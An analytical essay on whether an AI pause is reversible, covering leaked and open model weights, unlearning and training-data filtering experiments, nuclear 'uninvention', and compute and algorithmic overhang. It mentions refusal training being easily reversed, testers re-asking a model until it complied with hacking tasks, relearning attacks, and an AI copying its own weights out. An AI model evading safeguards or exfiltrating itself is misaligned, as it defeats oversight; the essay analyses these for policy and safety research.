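### Why nobody can recall published weights

Meta announced its LLaMA language models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. They spread through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server it could shut down to stop the sharing. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted or linked to copies, but people kept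 sharing them.

In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov got a small version of LLaMA running on a laptop. The same month, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 turning LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca and put a demonstration online. They took it down about a week later because of hosting costs and weak content filters. They could do this because the demonstration ran on their server, but neither they nor Meta could withdraw the copies of LLaMA on other people's computers.

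The leak seems to have done little serious harm, probably because LLaMA was less capable than the models behind ChatGPT. Meta made LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, available to almost anyone that July.

Revoking a licence would not have solved Meta's problem, because a licence only determines what people may lawfully do with a file, and the file works just as well without one. Revocation could still reduce ordinary use considerably, since large companies would probably comply and websites would remove their copies, but a criminal gang would ignore it. Many developers also publish models under licences such as Apache 2.0, which expressly makes the copyright permission irrevocable.

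The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who releases a model's weights also can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban those who misuse it or make everyone adopt a better safeguard. Before publishing a model, developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the requests a few times until it complied.

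The size of the best open models makes them somewhat easier to withdraw. 问舟 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT Home, put the full weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, which is still far too large for a home computer's graphics card. Most people will therefore use the model through cloud companies, which a government could order to drop it.

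Copying the file is much easier than running it. Over a one-gigabit connection, the full version takes about twelve hours to download and the compressed one about three, so a developer that changed its mind the next day would be too late to prevent copying. Size also becomes less of a barrier to running a capable model over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less.

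Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, and the developer may not know about the theft. A theft might do less damage than publication if the thief were a government that kept the weights secret. But the thief might also plan to misuse the model, and potential victims would have no warning. If an AI system copied its own weights to outside servers, its developer would face much the same problem.

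### How far open models are behind

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models are behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined benchmark. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, which followed on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

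The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have had unreleased models that reached these scores earlier, which would make the true gap larger.

Most other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. In hacking, the UK institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers can tune their models to public tests, even unintentionally.

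How K3.1 Pro compares with other models depends heavily on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on one general index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. But it came thirteenth in a ranking based on real users' sessions, though it was still the best open model.

The short lag between hosted and open models also limits what a developer can achieve by withdrawing a hosted model. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek's open V3 model roughly matched GPT-4o on a set of benchmarks by December 2024, more than a year before OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The retirement removed a personality that people liked, but very little capability. If a company discovered a dangerous skill in its newest model and withdrew it, an open model might have the same skill only a few months later.

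### Whether old models stop mattering

An irrevocable release may matter less over time. Few people have reason to use the original LLaMA now, although its weights still exist. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep learning to do more valuable work. The UK institute treats the gap as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

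This argument is reasonable for hacking if defenders act quickly enough. The safety researcher Henry Papadatos told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested a related weakness, which is that Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3, an open model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Those attacks stop working once users install the update. A criminal using a 2026 model in 2030 will also face software that defenders have checked with much better models.

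Biological weapons are harder to defend against in this way. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions biological capabilities among the dangers of removing a model's safeguards. If an open model could give someone enough help to make a dangerous virus, that help would be just as useful ten years later, even if newer models were far more capable. Protecting people against a new virus also takes time. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were unusually fast, took most of a year to develop.

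The total risk from a published model depends heavily on how quickly defences improve. Suppose the model adds a 0.5% chance of a successful biological attack in its first year. If better defences halve that chance every year, the total over twenty years is about 1% (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ...). If the chance stays the same, the total is 1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>, or about 9.5%. The real rate of decline is probably somewhere between these two cases. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders more carefully, and governments can detect outbreaks earlier and stockpile protective equipment, but these defences take years to build and none gives complete protection.

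Blaming the whole 9.5% on one release could also be wrong. By Commey's reasoning, a release matters less if another developer would soon have published an equally helpful model. But if every developer reasons this way, the models anyone can download will keep getting more capable, and no later decision can reverse that.

A pause would weaken the softening argument, which depends on closed models continuing to improve. If governments stopped frontier training but let other developers catch up to the limit, the gap between closed and open models could close within a year at the current lag, and defenders would lose their head start. Pausing the publication of weights as well would preserve the gap, but it would not remove the models already in circulation.

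Developers therefore have to look for lasting dangers before they publish. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes releasing models in tiers, with more openness only after a developer has demonstrated safety. Moonshot did some of this with K3.1 Pro. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced that ability before publishing the weights. But it first offered the model as a hosted service for only twelve days, which gave it very little time to learn from real use while it could still switch the model off.

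## Whether capabilities and knowledge can be removed

Before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, it tried to make the model worse at hacking. If developers could reliably remove dangerous skills, publishing weights would be much less risky. Pause advocates often argue that capabilities cannot be unlearned, which can mean either that developers can't reliably remove a skill from a model or that people can't forget how to build such models. The evidence about models comes from recent experiments, and the evidence about people mostly from the history of nuclear weapons.

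### Unlearning

Unlearning means altering a trained model to remove particular knowledge or a particular skill. Developers usually attempt it with fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a small set of examples. For instance, they might train a model to give wrong answers about a dangerous virus while keeping its answers on other subjects the same. The model then fails questions about the virus, but it may still contain the knowledge without using it.

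Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether unlearning removes information or only hides it. They applied an unlearning method to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so if the model's accuracy on the remaining fifth recovered, the answers must still have been in its weights.

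The retraining used only 628 questions. For facts the model had learned in its original training, it brought accuracy back to at least 88% of its original level with all three unlearning methods. Guessing inflates this figure a little. If the original model scored 80% on questions with four options, a retrained model at 88% of that level would score about 70%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the retraining would have restored about 45 of the 55 points above chance, or a little over 80%.

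Unlearning worked better on facts the researchers had added themselves. They fine-tuned a model on made-up birthdays, then tried to remove them. With two of the three methods, retraining brought back less than 35% of the accuracy, which is close to guessing. Knowledge from a model's original training, which is what developers usually want to remove, therefore seems much harder to erase than what it learned recently.

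Newer methods are better but still incomplete. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) combined two techniques, after which retraining restored some knowledge about biology and hacking, but substantially less. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that knowledge can return even when the later training is harmless. A July survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), reports that a small amount of further training can still quickly restore supposedly forgotten knowledge.

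Hiding knowledge may be good enough for a hosted model, whose users can't retrain it, but it is much weaker protection for a published one.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can instead prevent a model from learning something. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training text, then trained language models from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded 8 to 9% of the documents. On unrelated subjects, the models trained on filtered text did about as well as one trained on unfiltered text.

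The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, whereas other researchers had usually been able to undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

This is the most encouraging result so far, but 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion in the models' original training, and a government or large company could afford to train on far more. The models were also small. Kimi K3 is roughly 400 times larger, and a larger model might work out more of the missing material from what remained. The tests used multiple-choice questions about harmless topics related to biological weapons, so they measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

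The filtered models could also use the missing information if somebody supplied it along with a question. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but no defense O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information. An attacker would still have to find the information first, so the model would provide less help than one trained on it.

Filtering is easy to reverse for hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could connect a filtered model to a database of the missing material only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The developer could later disconnect the database without altering the model.

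However, filtering training data can't remove knowledge from a model that already exists. The developer has to train a replacement, which is expensive for a frontier model. A pause on large training runs might forbid that training unless the law made an exception for safer replacements.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove a skill

Moonshot filtered the training material for a much larger model, K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), it removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without this filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and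 the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

The filtering therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points), but it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. These scores are for the model as Moonshot released it, before anyone had tried to train the missing skill back in.

Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid publishing weights that would raise the limit of what open models can do in cyberattacks. It seems to have succeeded, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. By Commey's reasoning, K3.1 Pro then adds fairly little to what attackers could already get, though the unfiltered version might have added more.

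The effect was probably small because hacking relies on many ordinary programming skills that Moonshot wanted to keep. A good programmer who has never read about cyberattacks can still work out how some software might fail, but someone with a general knowledge of biology can't work out the result of an obscure experiment on a virus. Filtering therefore looks more promising for biological weapons than for hacking. This is fortunate because a published model's biological knowledge is likely to stay dangerous for longer than its hacking skills.

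### Whether people can forget how to build something

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people could, in a limited sense, uninvent nuclear weapons, though it is common to say that nobody can. Building a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but that words, equations and diagrams don't capture, such as how to ride a bicycle. People acquire it through practice, often alongside someone who already has it. If weapons design stopped for about two generations, the last experienced designers would die without passing on their skill. Their successors would have the documents but would still have to reinvent much of the work.

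*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints the article, gives evidence from the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who would direct the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 43 staff. Within three years it had about 3,000 technical staff, largely because the engineering was much harder than the physicists had expected.

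Later programmes also struggled, although their scientists knew a bomb was possible. All of them appear to have taken longer than the American one. US officials said China gave Pakistan a design that China had already tested, but Pakistan still needed several years to get a central part of it working. Iraq worked on a bomb from the mid-1970s and bought much of the equipment it needed, but had not succeeded by 1991. A lack of skilled staff delayed it, as did Israel's bombing of its reactor in 1981.

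MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers said they relied on judgement gained from tests and from older colleagues. During the halt in testing that began in 1958, designers came to trust their computer programs more, especially as senior staff left. After testing resumed, one test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. Designers who opposed a test ban had a reason to stress the value of experience, but the few who supported a ban did not deny that experience mattered.

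MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that the argument has limits. People would still know that a bomb can work, which would encourage them to keep trying. Nuclear power stations and the explosives industry would preserve some of the relevant skills, and somebody might find a cruder design that needed less skill. Losing tacit knowledge would mainly slow rebuilding, perhaps enough for other countries to notice it in time. They thought disarmament would also require governments that no longer wanted the weapons, as well as control of nuclear materials. Similarly, Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats disarmament as taking apart a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

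### How much AI skill is unwritten

AI developers have published far more of what they know than weapons laboratories have. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights with a technical report and parts of the software it used to train and run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. *How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the leading companies have few important technical secrets. Open models are not far behind those companies' models, even though open developers have less compute and worse data.

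Developers can also copy a method without seeing its details. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own within months. As with the bomb, seeing that a method worked probably persuaded others to put more effort into it.

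Unwritten skill still matters. Few organisations could copy GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* ranks a shortage of engineering expertise as the second-largest obstacle, behind access to compute but ahead of missing ideas about algorithms. Epoch AI also notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They could skip many of those experiments if published descriptions were enough.

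Some of this skill spreads when staff change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) cautions that AI workers may find it hard to apply their knowledge at a new company, because much of it depends on how their old company worked. This is probably less of a problem for people who move between frontier developers doing similar work.

Valuable methods are also hard to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and can leak through a chance remark or a visible screen. A company can lock model weights in a few secure servers, but it can't lock up what its researchers know. As more people learn a method, it becomes harder to keep secret and less likely to be lost.

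Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models could themselves preserve some of the skill. The models that a pause left running have learned from published papers and can write and correct training code. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI was perhaps speeding up companies' research noticeably but not decisively, and expected the effect to grow within a few years. Such models could help a new team rediscover methods that nobody had written down. The team would still need compute to test those methods, so limits on compute would slow it down more than the retirement of human experts would.

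### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold improvement each year, the same rate Scher and colleagues cite.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency improved about 3,360-fold over a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. The gap is much smaller when expressed as an annual rate, at 2.3-fold versus 2.7-fold.

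*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the claim that efficiency improves at a steady exponential rate, but it also notes that matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, now costs 600 times less. Part of that saving comes from cheaper hardware.

Progress that looks steady on average can also come from a few large jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published the better balance in 2022, so no ban could make people forget either one.

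A ban might do more to prevent new discoveries. The same research found that in very small training runs, of about 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a decade of better methods may have reduced the computation needed by only a factor of 20, less than the saving from better hardware. Researchers limited to small experiments might therefore miss ideas that help only at a large scale. But Scher and colleagues' limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would still allow training runs a hundred million times larger than those small ones, so researchers could still discover a lot unless the separate ban on research into training methods also worked.

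### What a long ban would let decay

How a ban would affect AI knowledge would depend on how long it lasted and what people could still do during it. The table gives rough expectations for a worldwide ban on frontier training that left existing models in use.

| Knowledge or resource | After five years | After forty years |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers, code and weights | Still available | Still available |
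| Knowledge that advanced AI is possible | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Unpublished training methods | Mostly remembered | Mostly forgotten, but open to rediscovery |
| Teams that managed the largest training runs | Scattered, but mostly still working | Retired |
| Skill in making advanced chips | Intact | Intact if factories still made such chips for other uses |

Making advanced chips depends on unwritten skill at least as much as making nuclear weapons does. But phones, games and scientific computing also need advanced chips, so a ban on AI training would leave most of this skill in use, much as nuclear power preserves some of the skill for making bombs. The skill would decay only if governments also restricted chipmaking, which would harm many industries unrelated to frontier AI. Factories that specialised in AI chips might still close or switch to other products after a training ban, and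 rebuilding that part of the supply chain could take years.

A ban could therefore make AI development slower to restart, but it could not uninvent AI. The delay would help enforce the ban, because a government that broke the ban would first have to assemble a team, which would then have to learn from failed training runs. But the delay would probably be shorter than for nuclear weapons, because so much of the knowledge is public and existing models could help.

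The same decay would make it harder to undo the ban if it proved unnecessary. After several decades, an AI industry could run short of skilled workers, as France's reactor builders did at Flamanville. It could also lose people who knew from experience how large models fail, just as weapons designers lost experienced colleagues during the halt in testing. Letting researchers keep training and studying models below the limit would preserve much of that experience, but it would also preserve some of the skill a country would need to break the ban.

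## What happens when a pause ends and computing power has grown

Skills may fade during a pause, but if factories keep making better chips while the law forbids larger models, a developer could train a far more powerful system on the day the ban ends than on the day it began. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman describes this compute overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

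Overhang, the computing power that builds up during a pause, complicates the claim that a pause is reversible. A government might repeal a ban in a day, but AI capabilities could then jump suddenly instead of resuming the gradual progress that the ban had interrupted.

### How a halt could lead to a jump

Suppose governments ban training larger models for five years, while companies keep buying chips to run existing ones. Steve Newman reported in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 380-fold in five years (2<sup>60/7</sup>). When the ban ended, a developer that had kept its share of the world's chips could use about 380 times as much compute to train its next model as it used for its last. By comparison, the compute used to train leading models has grown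 about a hundredfold since GPT-4.

The jump would be this large only if companies kept investing in chips during the pause, developers could quickly turn the extra compute into better models, and the ban ended all at once.

### Whether companies would keep buying chips

Better chips account for very little of that 380-fold growth. Belrose, who expected a pause to create an overhang, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 4 times as much computing power after five years and 16 times as much after ten. The remaining factor of about 95 over five years would have to come from companies spending far more on chips, which a pause might discourage.

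Jeffrey Heninger argued in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) that a pause would also slow progress in chips, because AI is one of their main markets. Chipmakers now depend on AI much more than they did in 2023, which strengthens the argument, but customers also need huge numbers of chips just to run existing models, which weakens it. Newman found that demand from AI agents was growing faster than supply in spring 2026, and that rental prices for four-year-old chips had begun to rise sharply. A pause that left existing models in use would preserve much of this demand for a few years. Eventually, though, customers would have adopted the permitted models wherever they were useful, and companies would have less reason to keep expanding.

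Construction times also affect how much compute would build up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and that the largest data centres often take several. Meta's Hyperion, for example, has a lead time of four to five years. During a pause of a year or two, projects that companies had already begun would keep adding compute. In a longer pause, companies could cancel later projects, and would then need years to rebuild after the pause ended.

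A short pause therefore probably wouldn't slow chip investment much, but it wouldn't create much overhang either. At the recent rate of growth, computing power would increase by a factor of only 1.8 in six months. A long pause could create far more overhang, but it is much less certain that companies would keep buying chips throughout it. Growth may slow in any case, since AI is commonly expected to be using most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, as Newman reports.

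### Whether developers could catch up

Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of progress. In one, capability depends on the compute and knowledge available at the time, so developers who resume after a two-year pause soon jump to the level they would have reached without it. In the other, developers resume at their old pace and stay two years behind. Stein-Perlman thinks reality is somewhere between the two models, but doesn't know where.

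Suppose somebody had trained a model in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute mattered most, and a developer with many unused chips could catch up quickly after a pause. If it would have been much worse, developers must have learned a lot from the models in between, and catching up would take longer. A training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations will probably go better if the same team completed one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier.

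Better models also help developers make further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting investors and researchers, producing useful data, and speeding up engineers' work on the next models. A pause would interrupt this, which is why Stein-Perlman considers a full catch-up unrealistic. A pause would also interrupt the supply of most other things developers need. If it reduced spending on chips, research, power supplies and recruitment together, developers with plenty of chips might still be short of people or electricity when it ended.

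Developers would also use some of the extra compute during the pause. Belrose pointed out that existing models produce better answers when they can generate many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and cheaper chips make this affordable. Society would then see some of the effects of growing compute before the pause ended, so the effects of ending it would be less surprising.

### How suddenly a pause would end

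A ban could end abruptly if its sunset clause took effect, a court struck it down, or a rival country's breakthrough frightened the government into repealing it. A company could also evade it. Stein-Perlman considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable, and recommends a limit that rises gradually rather than one that expires all at once.

Belrose doubted that this would be enough. She argued that even during a gradual exit, the compute that developers could legally use would grow faster than it would have without the pause. That is true if governments want to return to the old trend eventually, but they could instead let the limit rise at the old rate and accept that AI will stay several years behind where it would have been. Aguirre's figure of a hundred-million-fold increase in ten years works out to about sixfold a year. If the limit rose that fast after a pause, progress would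 resume at roughly its earlier pace, with no jump.

A gradual exit removes the danger only while everyone follows it, because the unused chips would still exist and a company or government that broke the limit could advance very quickly.

### Whether a jump is worse than no pause

Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps in progress. When progress is gradual, researchers can examine each system, correct its faults and use it to help check a slightly stronger one. A jump leaves them little time for this, and a pause could make the problem worse by limiting them to weaker models before the jump. Belrose saw the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as a warning, because safety researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and, in her view, achieved very little.

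But a pause also delays the danger, and this delay could easily outweigh the harm from faster development afterward. Suppose developers would take 24 months to get from today's models to ones that could cause a catastrophe, but after a three-year pause, the extra compute would let them do it in six. The dangerous models would then arrive after 42 months instead of 24. Researchers would gain 36 months with today's models but lose 18 months with the stronger, intermediate models.

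In this example, the pause helps safety research if a month of research on today's models is worth more than half a month on the stronger ones. Anyone who shares Belrose's view of the years before GPT-3 might doubt this, but today's models are much more useful to study than those of 2019, so the comparison is probably too pessimistic.

A pause looks better if developers would have moved quickly without one. If they would have needed only six months to get through the dangerous stretch, an overhang could take away at most six months of research with stronger models. The overhang argument is therefore strongest for people who expect slow progress without a pause and very fast progress after one. A jump might also be dangerous because governments and the public would have less time to adapt, which this comparison leaves out.

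### Heninger's search for other overhangs

If overhang is a general feature of technology, there should be past examples of it. Heninger looked for technologies whose progress stopped for an outside reason, such as a law or a war, while an important input kept improving. If overhang had occurred, progress would have risen quickly towards its old trend once the halt ended. Heninger found no good example in several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 case studies.

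The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend after a pause. The Second World War stopped attempts on the record after 1939, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. The record hardly moved until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke it for the first time, and it then rose very quickly for two years. It still didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Few people had put much money into the record, so the long wait may partly reflect a lack of interest.

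Fibre-optic cables fit the expected pattern better, because progress paused and then fully recovered, but no outside force caused the pause. Engineers had to make three improvements at once before the next generation would work. Nuclear power suggests that people don't usually expect an overhang after a restriction. Its advocates hope that lighter regulation could return construction costs to their 1960s level, but they don't expect costs to fall to where the 1960s trend would have put them by now.

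Heninger offered several explanations. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. A ban also makes a technology less exciting, so investors leave and talented people choose other careers. Without those investors and workers, progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. The first explanation offers little reassurance to pause supporters, however, since it rules out an overhang only if the restriction never fully ends.

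The useful sample is probably much smaller than several hundred graphs, because few technologies stop for an outside reason while their main input improves. A commenter on Heninger's post also suggested that AI is different from most technologies, whose progress is limited by research that stops during a ban. AI progress might instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper even if nobody was training frontier models.

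A LessWrong reader of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as an example, since the United States built warships very rapidly after the treaty's limits ended. Heninger found that the data were unreliable, sometimes off by a factor of ten. The size of a navy also depends mainly on the threat of war, so a wartime building programme is poor evidence that the treaty caused a jump.

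The burst of nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962 may be a better precedent than anything in the graphs, although it was closer to a backlog of tests than a leap in capability. The historical evidence makes a large jump seem less likely than simply extrapolating compute would suggest, but it can't rule one out for AI.

### Davidson's calculation

An overhang would be most dangerous if a pause began just before AI could take over AI research. Tom Davidson examined this case in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026). Under Plan A, a deal proposed by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would halt progress in AI software from about 2030 but keep building data centres. Davidson compares the new chips to dry tinder piled up beside a fire. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI and each generation speeds up the next.

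Under the plan, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute would make an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster. The 100-fold rise by 2033 would therefore make it about 25 times faster (5 × 5), and the 10,000-fold rise by 2040 would make it about 625 times faster (5<sup>4</sup>), which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

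Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the estimated speed-up for 2040. The AI Futures Project expects compute to grow by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. Davidson uses the middle of that range, which gives a speed-up of 625 times. The low end gives about 240 and the high end about 1,600. If each tenfold rise in compute made the explosion 2.5 times faster instead of 5, the middle estimate would fall from 625 to 39, and the explosion would take about nine days.

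The calculation also assumes that compute speeds up every part of the work. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that if an experiment takes a week to produce a result, no amount of compute can provide it on the first day. If such waiting makes up a tenth of the original year, the explosion takes at least 36.5 days, however many chips are available. It takes about 50 days if everything else is sped up 25-fold, and about 37 days if everything else is sped up 625-fold. The chips added between 2033 and 2040 would therefore matter much less than Davidson's figures imply, though 37 days is still very little time for governments to respond.

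More compute would also allow more companies and countries to start an intelligence explosion. Davidson worries that this would make the pause unstable. A government that thought a rival could secretly reach superintelligence within a week might decide to break the pause first.

How much the growth in computing power adds to the danger depends on what would have happened without the deal to pause. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway, making it faster can't do much more harm. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented any explosion, the deal could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

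The AI Futures Project knows about the problem, and Plan A relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres if the deal fails. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by one of the plan's co-authors, accepts that a breakdown could easily leave the risk higher than if there had been no slowdown. It also cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years.

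Even so, the co-author puts the chance of a great future at 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown and 20% without one. These are personal estimates, but they show that someone can take overhang seriously and still favour a pause.

### Algorithmic overhang

Researchers can also discover better methods during a pause and save them until it ends. This algorithmic overhang could take effect even more suddenly than a compute overhang, because nobody has to build anything to use a new method. Under Plan A, companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. As Davidson points out, a country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden algorithms almost immediately.

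If a pause limited only training compute, developers would use better methods on smaller models during the pause and could combine those methods with far more compute once it ended. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods dramatically. Limits might do so only if they were 10 to 100 times below the compute developers used for frontier models in 2025.

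As calculated earlier, five years of better methods would multiply what a developer can do with a given amount of compute by about 243 at the recent rate of progress, or by about 14 at a slower one. Multiplying either figure by the growth in compute gives a rough idea of how much more a developer could do with its first large training run after a five-year pause.

| Assumption | Growth in compute | Gain from better methods | Combined gain |
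|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips stays flat and research slows | 4 | 14 | 56 |
| Spending on chips keeps growing but research slows | 380 | 14 | about 5,300 |
| Both continue at recent rates | 380 | 243 | about 92,000 |

The highest figure is probably much too high. Researchers would have tested the new methods only on models below the limit, and some methods that work on small models work less well on large ones. Still, even a 56-fold gain could produce a noticeable jump. If a law controlled only chips or only methods, the other would keep accumulating.

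Davidson considers doing the opposite of Plan A by stopping the construction of chip factories and data centres while letting software improve slowly. This has serious drawbacks. New methods leak to secret projects much more easily than data centres do, and a larger model that reasons in readable text may be safer than a smaller one whose reasoning nobody can read. But the choice would be easier to reverse. If software proved too risky, governments could allow more data centres, but they would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. Davidson therefore leans towards starting with software, without being sure that it is safer.

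### When a faster restart lowers the risk

Even if a pause leads to a faster restart, the total risk doesn't have to rise. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from a model that already exists. It depends on how capable the model is and adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from building a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances. A pause stops step hazard for a while, but state hazard continues.

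Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan adds up the danger over time as a cumulative hazard, H, and converts it to a probability with 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. A 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of about 1.386, which Gan splits equally between state hazard and step hazard.

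Now suppose a developer pauses and nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. Compute keeps growing, so the developer moves through the later levels of capability faster when it resumes. It spends less time with each of those more dangerous models. If the pause lasts δ months and begins at month z, when capability has reached F<sub>*</sub>, the total hazard changes by

ΔH = δh(F<sub>*</sub>) − ∫ h(F) t<sub>0</sub>′(F) × C / (e<sup>γt<sub>0</sub>(F)</sup> + C) dF,

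where C = e<sup>γz</sup>(e<sup>γδ</sup> − 1), and the integral runs from F<sub>*</sub> to the final capability, 1.

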